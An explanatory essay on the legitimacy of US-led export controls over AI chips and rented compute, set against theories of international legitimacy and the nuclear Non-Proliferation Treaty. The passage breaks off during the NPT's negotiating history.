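# Is it legitimate for a few supplier states to control global access to AI compute?

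## Who controls access to AI compute today, and by what legal means?

AI compute is the processing capacity, owned or rented, that developers need to train and run artificial intelligence models. It comes mostly from AI chips, specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 that data centres use by the thousand. No country makes the most advanced chips alone, and their production depends on firms in five supplier states: the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan ("state" here implies no position on Taiwan's statehood). Other countries are importing states, which have to buy chips or rent compute. The five governments, above all the American one, can therefore decide who gets large amounts of AI compute.

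Governments and scholars disagree about whether the five hold that power legitimately, meaning that they have the right to make rules that others have reason to follow. Critics say this arrangement repeats the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which five states may keep nuclear weapons while all other parties promise never to acquire them. Defenders reply that AI has military uses and that no state owes its rivals the means to build weapons. The rules are mostly American regulations, which the US government has rewritten several times since October 2022, most recently on 19 November 2026.

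### One chip, five suppliers

An AI chip multiplies large grids of numbers very fast, using thousands of small calculating units at once. An ordinary processor can do the same arithmetic, but far too slowly to train a large model.

Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States, using software from other American companies, chiefly Cadence and Synopsys. Nvidia owns no factory for the chip, so Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) prints the circuit onto silicon wafers. The finest layers require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. TSMC's plants also use American machines to deposit, etch and inspect thin layers of material, and Japanese machines from Tokyo Electron. Japanese firms supply most of the light-sensitive chemicals and many of the wafers. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to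 avoid leaving it idle. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply of this memory, and the American firm Micron makes most of the rest. TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a single package, a difficult step that has by itself limited the output of AI chips.

The five do not have equal power. Without ASML or TSMC, production of the best chips would stop almost everywhere, whereas memory buyers can choose among three makers. The United States makes few of these chips at home, but its software and machinery are used at nearly every stage of production, including in the other suppliers' factories, and American export law relies on this.

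### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a seller needs an export licence under these rules depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. A licence requirement is not in itself a ban. Its effect depends largely on the review policy, under which BIS may start from a presumption of denial or weigh each application case by case.

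A second instrument, the Entity List, names foreign companies and institutions that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence. The Chinese firm Huawei has been on it since 2019. In September 2025 BIS extended the same restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the list. It then suspended the extension from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

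The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan for a buyer in Malaysia. Even if no American company handles the chip, it counts as a direct product of American technology because the plant runs on American software and machinery. American law then treats it much like a chip shipped from California. If the regulations require a licence for Malaysia, the shipper must get one from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). A foreign company that ignores this risks fines and a place on the Entity List, which restricts its access to American suppliers. TSMC could not run its plants for long without those suppliers, so the United States can put pressure on it without the help of a Taiwanese court.

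BIS has widened the rule in steps. In December 2024 it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended the rule to chip-making equipment from third countries, and the same package added controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to Squire Patton Boggs's *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the purpose was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic semiconductor industry. A month later, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS extended its jurisdiction to all advanced AI chips that have the required American link, wherever they are made.

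### What the other four control themselves

The United States imposes almost all controls on finished AI chips. The other four governments matter mainly because of the inputs to chipmaking, and two of them have adopted substantial equipment controls of their own.

The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China, and American officials lobbied the Dutch government heavily against such exports from 2018. In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with Washington, but none of the three governments published the text. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment that July. The Dutch followed in September with a licence requirement for ASML's more advanced deep ultraviolet machines, an older type, and widened it a year later. Both governments cited national security and avoided naming China.

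The timing makes American pressure hard to deny, though it does not prove that the Netherlands and Japan would have done nothing alone. They also had a practical reason to act, because BIS could have reached many of the machines through their American components, and controlling their own exports kept their own licensing offices in charge. The December 2024 BIS rules left Dutch and Japanese equipment outside the new foreign direct product rule but gave South Korea and Taiwan no such exemption.

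In November 2024, the United States ordered TSMC to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025. South Korea's controls are the least extensive. It licenses strategic goods in general but has adopted no chip-equipment controls on the scale of those in the Netherlands or Japan. Its two memory makers need US permission to buy American tools for their large factories in China.

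### Tiers that no exporter had to observe

BIS began the American controls on 7 October 2022 and aimed them at China. In its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it said their purpose was to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance, without unduly interfering with commercial trade. That revision, issued in October 2023, also required a licence for advanced chips meant for any company headquartered in China, even if the chips went to a third country.

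Until January 2025, importing states that were neither suppliers nor targets of the controls were mostly uninvolved. The AI Diffusion Rule would have ended that. BIS published it as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the last week of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence for AI chips worldwide and sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier held the United States and 18 partners, including the other four supplier states, and their companies could buy nearly without limit. The bottom tier held China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes, which could expect to be refused licences. The remaining countries, well over a hundred, each got a quota of about 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in American rules, and 790 million TPP is roughly 50,000 H100s.

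Companies could exceed the quota if they were approved as a "validated end user". Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* described two versions of this status. A company from the top tier could obtain a single authorisation to build data centres around the world. A company from a middle-tier country could apply for a national authorisation, which capped its cumulative TPP. Firms with the same security practices would thus have had different rights depending on where they were headquartered.

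The general compliance date for the rule was 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells's *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, that its officers would not enforce it in the meantime, and that a replacement would come "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The announcement was a press release, and that November Senator Elizabeth Warren formally asked the Comptroller General to decide its legal status, according to Pillsbury. The text of the tiers stayed in the regulations for eighteen months.

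The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the three tiers but never enforced them, and it formally rescinded them in November 2026. Accounts of the United States dividing the world into three classes of chip buyer therefore describe a plan that was never carried out. Older controls continued to apply. In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that chips for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent still needed a licence, because that requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule.

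BIS then loosened its policy towards China itself. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, moved sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. (The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory.) To protect American buyers, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and the orders may not take foundry capacity away from American ones. The Chinese recipient must also screen its customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

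### The rule of November 2026

Remote use remained a gap in the controls, because a Chinese company that could not buy the best chips could rent time on them abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became four of the ten largest importers of AI chips while data centres there sold computing power into China. BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. The rule has been in force since 19 November 2026, and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Federal Register text covers the same chips as earlier rules but replaces the term "AI" with "Super Intelligence (SI)".

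Much of the rule depends on Country Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, as The Vanguard USA reported in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The table shows who needed an American licence for advanced AI chips in December 2026.

| Buyer or destination | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
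| Company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the chips go | Yes |
| About 40 countries on earlier control lists | Yes |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient has a US headquarters or parent and the seller reports monthly |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, except for a short list of approved companies |
| Data centre abroad that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries | Yes, even if an American company runs it |
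| Most other countries, such as Germany or Japan | Not on grounds of destination |

The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to only about 760 H100 chips. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, gives a figure of 750 chips, which matches an H100 TPP rounded to 16,000. By comparison, xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis opened in 2024 with 100,000 H100s. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (WilmerHale, 2026) notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company import more than twice the new threshold without a licence, as a small order.

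BIS counts the computing power that customers from the listed countries receive, not the total size of the data centre. Linked sites count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading those customers over several sites. Computing power also counts if it is sold through a middleman, or to a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company. Holland & Knight stressed in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) that if a data centre cannot or will not show who its customers are, the exporter is treated as knowing that the use is forbidden. Data centres that already served covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The one notable exception is for systems that only recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do.

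BIS's authority to do all this is less clear. WilmerHale pointed out that the bureau had earlier advised companies that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, and that it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over such sales. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS nonetheless maintains that the October 2023 wording already covered chips bought for a data centre whose main remote user was a Chinese company, and it has invited firms that read the wording otherwise to report themselves. Morrison Foerster called the bureau's claims about past deployments "contestable", though the bureau's earlier advice seems to justify stronger criticism. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the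 rule, which WilmerHale took as a sign of a split within the government.

The licence requirement for the five countries has firmer legal ground because it concerns ordinary shipments of goods. BIS justified it by "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning the transfer of controlled goods to unauthorised buyers. When judging applications, it will consider how effective the country's own export controls are and how well its officials cooperate with American enforcement. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, a lower standing in the American system, or the listing of their companies. American-owned recipients are exempt, so Microsoft can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence while a Malaysian company there has to apply for one. BIS presumably reasons that it can hold an American parent to account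 at home, but the exemption still gives preference based on ownership, although the rule is about the risk of the destination.

A chip designer's nationality also affects whether it can have chips made. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which BIS issued in January 2025, requires foundries such as TSMC to presume that certain advanced chips are AI chips unless they can show otherwise. The November rule removes some of the ways to show this. It also requires a foundry to get a licence before transferring an advanced data-centre chip to any destination, unless BIS has "approved" or "authorized" the designer. Holland & Knight explained that only designers headquartered in Taiwan or in two groups of countries friendly to Washington can qualify as authorized. Israel is in neither group, so an Israeli start-up needs individual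 approval, or its foundry needs a licence to deliver the chips the start-up designed.

In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) moved the United Arab Emirates into one of its most favoured groups, citing a close military and commercial partnership, but kept the licence requirement for AI chips except where the recipient is an approved entity. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* identifies the approved Emirati firms as G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, and its affiliate Core42, whose approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. Eight American AI companies are also approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* (2026). Holland & Knight lists the UAE licence among the new requirements of November, although most other accounts of the rule mention only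 the five countries. In substance little changed for the Emirates, since approved entities can buy without a licence and others must apply.

BIS removed the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers, quotas and control on the trained parameters of AI models, but it kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for AI chips (National Law Review, 2026). US legal reach over foreign-made chips is therefore as wide as in the Biden plan, and officials can require licences for another country by adding its name to a list.

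### National laws, and a treaty that does not exist

Pax Silica is the closest thing to a club of suppliers. The US State Department launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from critical minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, Israel and Australia signed its declaration with the United States. The Netherlands and Taiwan, two of the five supplier states, did not join at the start, though the Netherlands attended the launch and Taiwan took part as a guest. Qatar, the UAE and India signed early in 2026, and the signatories include several importing states.

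Its declaration is a non-binding political statement that doesn't oblige anyone to grant or refuse a licence and gives members no vote on American rules. Eleven months after signing, Singapore was among the five countries that need licences, and Israel's chip designers failed the nationality test. The older Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export control lists, also leaves licensing decisions to each member.

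The current regime is a set of loosely aligned national laws, with one government's law also applying in the territory of the others. Any of the five governments can change its own rules without anyone else's approval, as Washington did by press release in May 2025.

Some researchers and officials instead want a treaty that would use the same chokepoints for an agreed purpose. States might accept a compute cap, an upper limit on the computing power in a training run, a data centre or a whole country, and inspections to verify it. Supplier states would then sell chips only to states that had joined. ASML and TSMC would remain indispensable, and some buyers would still go without chips. But states would negotiate the rules, and the suppliers could agree to limits on themselves, whereas American export regulations place no such limits on the United States.

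## What would make control by a few states legitimate?

Under both the present American rules and the treaty that some researchers propose, a few governments would decide who gets advanced chips. To judge either arrangement, we need an account of what gives anyone the right to make rules for others. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) offers one for international bodies. It holds that an institution is legitimate if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if those under the rules have "content-independent" reasons to follow them or at least not to obstruct them. Such reasons hold whether or not a person likes the particular rule. For example, someone who has agreed to a club's rules has a reason to keep even the silly ones. For chips, the question is whether a data-centre operator in Johor who thinks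 the threshold of 12 million TPP is far too low has any reason to respect it apart from fear of the Entity List.

Legality alone does not make control by a few states legitimate. Congress could pass the Remote Access Security Act and end the doubt about whether BIS may control rented computing power. The November 2026 rule would then have a firm basis in American law, but the operator in Johor would have had no more say in it than before.

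An institution can also be legitimate without being fully just. Suppose every state joined a treaty allowing suppliers to sell to the highest bidder. Poor countries would get few chips, and many people would call that unjust, but the treaty could still bind its members if they had helped write it and could seek changes. Buchanan and Keohane distinguish legitimacy from justice partly because people disagree about what justice requires. They also think progress towards justice needs working institutions, which nobody could build if only perfectly just ones deserved support.

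An effective rule may lack legitimacy. TSMC obeys American licensing rules because it depends on American suppliers, so its obedience is evidence of American power rather than legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy, the belief that a rule-maker has the right to rule, is different from both power and actual legitimacy. Singapore's signature on the Pax Silica declaration suggests that its government accepted American leadership on chip supply, but it could be wrong that the United States deserves that trust.

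### Consent and its rivals

The traditional test is state consent. States are sovereign equals, so only their own agreement can limit their freedom. In *Fairness in International Law and Institutions*, the international lawyer Thomas Franck derives this idea from social contract theory, in which people without a government are free and equal until they agree to limits. International lawyers since Grotius have applied that theory to states. Franck quotes the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to presume any restriction on a state's independence, as a statement of this older view. For chips, the principle supports both sides, because Malaysia never agreed to American licensing and the United States never gave up its freedom to withhold goods on security grounds.

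Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states is not enough to make an institution legitimate. Many governments abuse their own citizens, and they cannot give an institution a right to rule that they lack themselves. A weak state's consent may also be barely voluntary. Small democracies join the World Trade Organization because staying out would cost them too much, and a treaty that made membership the condition for buying chips would put similar pressure on every importing state. A long list of signatories would therefore be weak evidence that the treaty was legitimate. Buchanan and Keohane also do not require every state's consent, because that would give tyrannies a veto. They strongly presume, however, that an institution is illegitimate unless democracies that respect their citizens' rights continue to consent to it. All five supplier states are democracies, but so are Brazil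 and Indonesia, whose companies came under the licence requirement in November.

They add three criteria to this presumption. An institution must not persist in violating the least disputed human rights, such as physical security and subsistence. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do much better. It must also have integrity, meaning its conduct must not depart grossly from its declared goals and procedures. Their example of a failure is the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which relaxed its lending conditions in the 1990s for countries with powerful patrons.

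American chip controls probably meet the human rights standard, at least while nobody's food or medical care depends on AI compute. The integrity standard is harder to meet, because BIS defends the controls as national security measures, but its January 2026 policy on sales to China also reserved supply for American buyers. Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), by the law student Shivam Kumar, lists a 25 per cent tariff on foreign-made chips among the conditions of those sales. A rule can serve both security and commercial aims, but the more it serves the commercial ones, the less of it the security justification covers.

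Outsiders often cannot find out whether an institution meets such criteria. Buchanan and Keohane therefore also require it to publish its reasons, supply usable information, and let critics challenge even whom it answers to. If it persistently refuses, people may presume that it fails the criteria. An institution that meets more of the criteria has a stronger claim to legitimacy. However, Buchanan and Keohane wrote about multilateral bodies, and BIS is an office of one government, so their standard fits a future chip treaty more easily than it fits American regulations.

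In a 1990 book whose argument he later restated, Franck asked why states mostly obey rules that nobody can force on them. He thought that states are more likely to comply with a rule when they believe it came about through "right process", and that four properties encourage this belief.

- Determinacy means that the text has a clear meaning. A 1958 convention let the continental shelf extend as far as anyone could exploit the seabed, which in effect set no limit. Its 1982 successor gave distances and depths.
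- Symbolic validation covers the signs of authority, such as the blue helmets that help lightly armed UN peacekeepers to restrain stronger forces.
- Coherence requires like treatment of like cases, and a principle behind every exception.
- Adherence means that the rule rests on the international community's accepted ways of making rules.

The 12 million TPP threshold is about as determinate as a rule can be. The November rule looks weakest on coherence. Franck imagines a plan to forgive the debts of countries whose names begin with the letters A to M, which nobody would accept because the alphabet has nothing to do with debt. He contrasts it with trade preferences for poor countries, which depart from equal treatment but serve the trading system's purpose of expanding trade for all. The exemption for American-owned data centres in Malaysia would need a similar defence. If the principle is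 that a reliable government can punish the parent company, the exemption should also cover data centres with Dutch or Japanese parents, but it does not.

Buchanan and Keohane complain that Franck's 1990 book does not clearly separate the right to rule from the belief in that right. The complaint seems fair, because Franck's four properties explain why states might accept a rule, but a rule could be clear, consistent and solemn even if its makers had no right to impose it.

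Scharpf (1998), *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, distinguishes two kinds of democratic legitimacy. "Input" legitimacy, or government by the people, comes from decisions that express the preferences of the governed. "Output" legitimacy, or government for the people, comes from decisions that solve their common problems. Both become harder to secure when one country's choices affect another. For example, the German central bank had Germany's authority to set interest rates, but those rates could cause unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. Similarly, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, answers to an elected president whom Indonesian voters cannot remove.

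Supporters of chip controls therefore have to argue mainly from results that benefit the people under the rules. A gain to American security alone gives an Indonesian firm no reason to comply, but a lower risk of catastrophe everywhere might. The attitude of other governments also matters in practice, because BIS needs officials in Kuala Lumpur and Singapore to stop diversion. *Reflections on multilevel legitimacy* (Scharpf, 2007) describes a similar dependence in the European Union, a "government of governments" that relies on its member states to carry out its law.

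### Does refusing to sell wrong anyone?

A supplier might answer that these tests don't apply to it, because it governs nobody and merely declines to sell. Governments do have a recognised right to control what leaves their territory, and Völkerrechtsblog accepts that international law limits this right only modestly. Washington has long used it. *Silicon Borders*, an essay in The Cairo Review, reports that by 1987 the Reagan administration had spent years debating whether to let India buy a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department eventually licensed a mid-powered Cray.

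There is also no general duty to trade. Being the only possible provider of a good does not show that someone owes it to anyone. Buchanan and Keohane call the assumption that it does "duty dumping".

A supplier state can also argue that some sales would be wrong. A state that arms a likely aggressor shares responsibility for any attack that follows, and AI can be used in intelligence, cyber warfare and weapons design. This is a strong reason to refuse chips to the aggressor and to any middleman who would pass them on. It does little to justify restricting a Brazilian hospital network, unless there is a real risk that the chips would be diverted and a lighter safeguard would not contain that risk.

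The most ambitious argument is that every country gains if dangerous AI spreads slowly. In this view, which the Cairo Review essay describes and then disputes, a leader with a few years' "cushion" has time to develop the technology safely, whereas a close race encourages haste. The argument holds only if the leader uses that time for safety, which American export rules do not require.

The supplier's arguments also justify different acts. Sovereignty and the freedom not to trade justify an American company's refusal to sell its own product. They do much less to justify the foreign direct product rule, which lets Washington stop a willing Taiwanese seller from supplying a willing Malaysian buyer. American officials can say that TSMC accepted conditions when it bought American machines, but BIS widened those conditions after TSMC had equipped its plants and had no alternative supplier. Only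 the arguments from harm could justify that sort of interference, so Washington needs evidence of harm.

#### Fair terms of trade

The Cairo Review essay bases its first objection on the philosopher Aaron James's view of world trade. James sees trade as a cooperative practice that should bring fair gains to all who take part, so he considers rules that favor some participants over others unjust. He thinks strict intellectual property rules are unjust in this way when the WTO applies them to developing countries. The essay argues that chip restrictions may also disadvantage countries that already start behind.

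Even if fairness governs trade, a supplier can point out that WTO rules contain a security exception, which importing states accepted when they joined. A refusal on real security grounds would then be within the agreed terms. James's argument applies more strongly to measures that help the supplier's own firms, such as the exemption for American-owned recipients. The essay's claim about effects is also dated. It appeared in 2025 and was written with the AI Diffusion Rule's limits on all but 18 partner countries in mind. In December 2026 most destinations need no licence, and for poor countries the price of chips is probably a greater obstacle than BIS's controls.

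#### Coercion

The philosopher Laura Valentini holds that coercion needs a justification that respects everyone subject to it. The Cairo Review essay concludes from this that chip controls are wrong once their effects are severe enough, because the United States imposes them on people who had no say.

In *Coercion and (global) justice*, Valentini (2009) distinguishes "interactional" coercion, which a particular person or government exercises, from "systemic" coercion, which works through a system of rules that enough people support. Interactional coercion calls for principles about when states may interfere with one another, and systemic coercion calls for principles of socioeconomic justice. An American threat to put a foreign company on the Entity List looks interactional, so Washington must justify the interference but doesn't owe anyone a fair share of the world's chips on that basis.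 To argue for fair shares on Valentini's account, a critic would also have to show that supplier laws, patents and contracts together form a coercive system, which is plausible.

A refusal to sell may not count as coercion at all, because declining to offer people a benefit ordinarily leaves them as free as they were. This reasoning applies to a company that keeps its own chips, but not to a government that uses threats to stop a third party from selling its chips.

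Philosophers who agree that the global order is coercive disagree about what follows. Hassoun argues that coercive international institutions must ensure that the people they coerce can secure basic necessities such as food, water and medicines. AI compute is not on that list, though it could affect the supply of things that are. Valentini (2014), in *Two Pictures of the Global-justice Debate*, defends a standard above assistance but below full equality between the world's people. Tan (2014), in *Sufficiency, Equality and the Consequences of Global Coercion*, thinks she has not done enough to rule out equality. The coercion argument therefore implies that supplier states must justify their control, but it does not establish how much compute anyone is due.

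#### Interdependence and resources

The political theorist Charles Beitz argued that economic interdependence between nations creates duties of justice between them. The Cairo Review essay extends this argument to AI infrastructure, which it compares to energy, water and trade routes. It argues that states should share access fairly because economies increasingly need this infrastructure, even though people made it.

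Compute resembles oil in that a few places supply it, most countries cannot produce it, and many industries may come to rely on it. But the strongest reason for sharing natural resources is that nobody earned the oil beneath their country. ASML's machines took decades of engineering and investment, which gives their makers a claim to them that no one has to a mineral deposit. Factories can also make more chips, and users can rent computing power from another continent, so a country may have access to compute without owning any chips.

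The essay's comparison with infrastructure is more promising. A railway or power grid costs a great deal to build and little to extend to one more user, so a single provider tends to win, and regulators often respond by requiring access on fair terms. The essay treats AI infrastructure as similar, but it uses the term to cover chips, data, models and cloud services. This cost pattern fits a finished model much better than a chip. Anyone with a capable data centre can run a copy of a published model, but an hour that one customer uses on an H100 is unavailable to anyone else.

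If the analogy supports anything, it supports fair access to models and rented compute, and it does so more strongly as economies come to depend on them. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) takes a related approach, connecting AI capacity in the Global South to human rights duties of participation and equity. It proposes phased access to compute alongside the use of openly published models. Such proposals do not require dividing chips equally.

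#### The right to development

The UN General Assembly's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development entitles every person and all peoples to take part in development and enjoy its benefits, and it gives states a duty to cooperate in removing obstacles to development. Kumar argues in a Völkerrechtsblog article that if one state rations the infrastructure of modern economies according to its security preferences, an executive order can in effect cancel this right. He also appeals to the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter.

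The legal argument is weak. The declaration is not binding, the United States voted against it, and its general duty to cooperate does not oblige anyone to sell a particular product. Sovereign equality gives states equal legal standing, but it is compatible with very unequal supplies and protects the exporter's freedom as well as the importer's. Kumar also sometimes writes about country tiers as if the abandoned Biden plan were in force.

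Kumar's complaint about procedure still holds despite these objections. A country under special licensing has no international forum in which to contest its position, no right to an explanation and no appeal. BIS did publish a reason for the November requirement, the risk of diversion, and it accepts comments, but BIS itself judges both the reason and the comments. Kumar admits that fairer criteria would still sort states into groups, and that technologically strong states would have more influence over the criteria. He still thinks shared rules would be better, and cites the 1996 replacement of CoCom, the Western bloc's Cold War export committee, by the Wassenaar Arrangement, which admitted more states and published its control lists.

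### A catastrophe averted without consent

Suppose the five supplier states learn that AI training above a certain scale is likely to give small groups the means to start a pandemic. They cut off chips to every country that will not accept a compute cap. Most governments never agreed to this and many protest, but the policy works.

If consent is strictly necessary, the policy is illegitimate, however many lives it saves. By Scharpf's criteria, it fails on input legitimacy but does very well on output legitimacy, because it also protects the excluded populations. Franck would ask whether the cap also applies to the suppliers. If their own companies continue to train models larger than the cap allows, the policy treats like cases differently and may not avert the danger at all.

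Buchanan and Keohane allow for such emergencies. An institution that fails one or two of their criteria may still be legitimate if there is no feasible alternative, if the prospect without it is "sufficiently grim", and if it has the means and the will to correct its defects. They make this exception to their substantive criteria, but their treatment of consent is similarly flexible, because an institution that restrains a democracy waging an unjust war does not lose its legitimacy merely because that democracy objects.

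The suppliers could thus claim a provisional right to act while they opened the arrangement to others, but not a permanent one. Similarly, a person may rightly grab the steering wheel to prevent a crash without gaining the right to keep driving.

The harder problem is that real suppliers would be judging their own case. Nobody can observe a catastrophe that did not happen, and The Cairo Review warns that governments in a crisis tend to overstate the threat and the need for their own powers. The exception is credible only if outsiders can examine the evidence and the emergency measures expire unless others agree to renew them.

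### Six questions for any regime

The theories and objections suggest six questions for judging whether a regime is legitimate, though no single test covers every case. A regime can be legitimate without passing all six, but each failure weakens its claim.

1. Did the states under the rules consent to them? Consent counts for more when a state could have refused without losing access to chips altogether.
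2. Does the regime treat like cases alike? An exception needs a reason connected with the regime's purpose, and the reason must hold for every state to which it applies.
3. Do the rule-makers bind themselves? A compute cap that stopped at the suppliers' borders would protect their lead as well as anyone's safety.
4. Do the states and people affected have a say? This need not mean one vote for each state. Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, notes that under the philosopher Thomas Christiano's theory, equal votes on matters where states have unequal stakes would themselves produce illegitimate law.
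5. Can anyone independent review the decisions? A refused buyer would need to know the reason, and the reviewer would need the power to change the result.
6. Do the excluded share the gains? Safety from a common danger is one such gain, and access to models or rented compute could be another.

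## Why is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called discriminatory?

Critics who call chip controls unfair often point to the NPT, which lets only five of its 191 parties keep nuclear weapons. Because the treaty explicitly treats similar states differently, its defenders have to show that the difference has a good reason, is temporary, or does more good than harm.

### The treaty's two classes

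The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), separates the two classes of state by date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. No state can qualify by anything it does now. India, which first exploded a device in 1974, could join the treaty only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, so it would have to give up its weapons. Changing the date would require an amendment, and Article VIII lets each of the five veto any amendment.

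Article I forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, and from helping non-nuclear states make them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to receive or make nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Neither article limits how many weapons the five may build.

Article III requires non-nuclear states to accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspections, known as safeguards, on all their peaceful nuclear material, to check that they don't divert it to bombs. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states accept some safeguards voluntarily. The political scientist Tannenwald, in *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, reports that inspectors see only a tiny fraction of the five's facilities, and contrasts this with the chemical and biological weapons treaties, which put the same bans on every party.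 There is little point in checking for secret bomb-making in a country that can legally have nuclear weapons. But inspections cost money and can expose commercial secrets, and that burden falls mainly on the non-nuclear states.

The same article bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process it, to a non-nuclear state unless safeguards cover the material. Export controls therefore have a basis in the treaty itself.

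Under Article IV, all parties have an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and those with the technology should help the others. Article V promised non-nuclear states cheap access to the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, but this was never carried out. The right in Article IV holds only if its use conforms with Articles I and II. This condition causes problems because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for a bomb.

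Article VI requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date, on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general disarmament. It sets no deadline and provides for no inspections. It commits the parties to negotiate rather than to disarm, although the International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that they must also bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

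Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The article also gave the treaty a first term of 25 years, after which a majority would decide how long to extend it. According to *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* (Granoff, 2021), Germany, Italy and Sweden were among the states that had refused to accept a permanent treaty.

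### When did the bargain begin?

Diplomats usually describe these articles as a bargain in which the non-nuclear states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the five promised to work towards disarmament and everyone gained access to civil nuclear technology. Historians disagree about whether the parties made that bargain in 1968 or whether it is a later interpretation of the treaty.

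Ireland proposed a non-proliferation treaty at the United Nations in 1958. According to the lecture notes of Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), experts then worried mostly about American plans to share nuclear weapons with West Germany and other NATO allies. The United States and the Soviet Union committed to a treaty only after China's 1964 nuclear test, which they feared would lead many other countries to follow. Formal negotiations opened in Geneva in 1965, with the two superpowers as permanent co-chairs.

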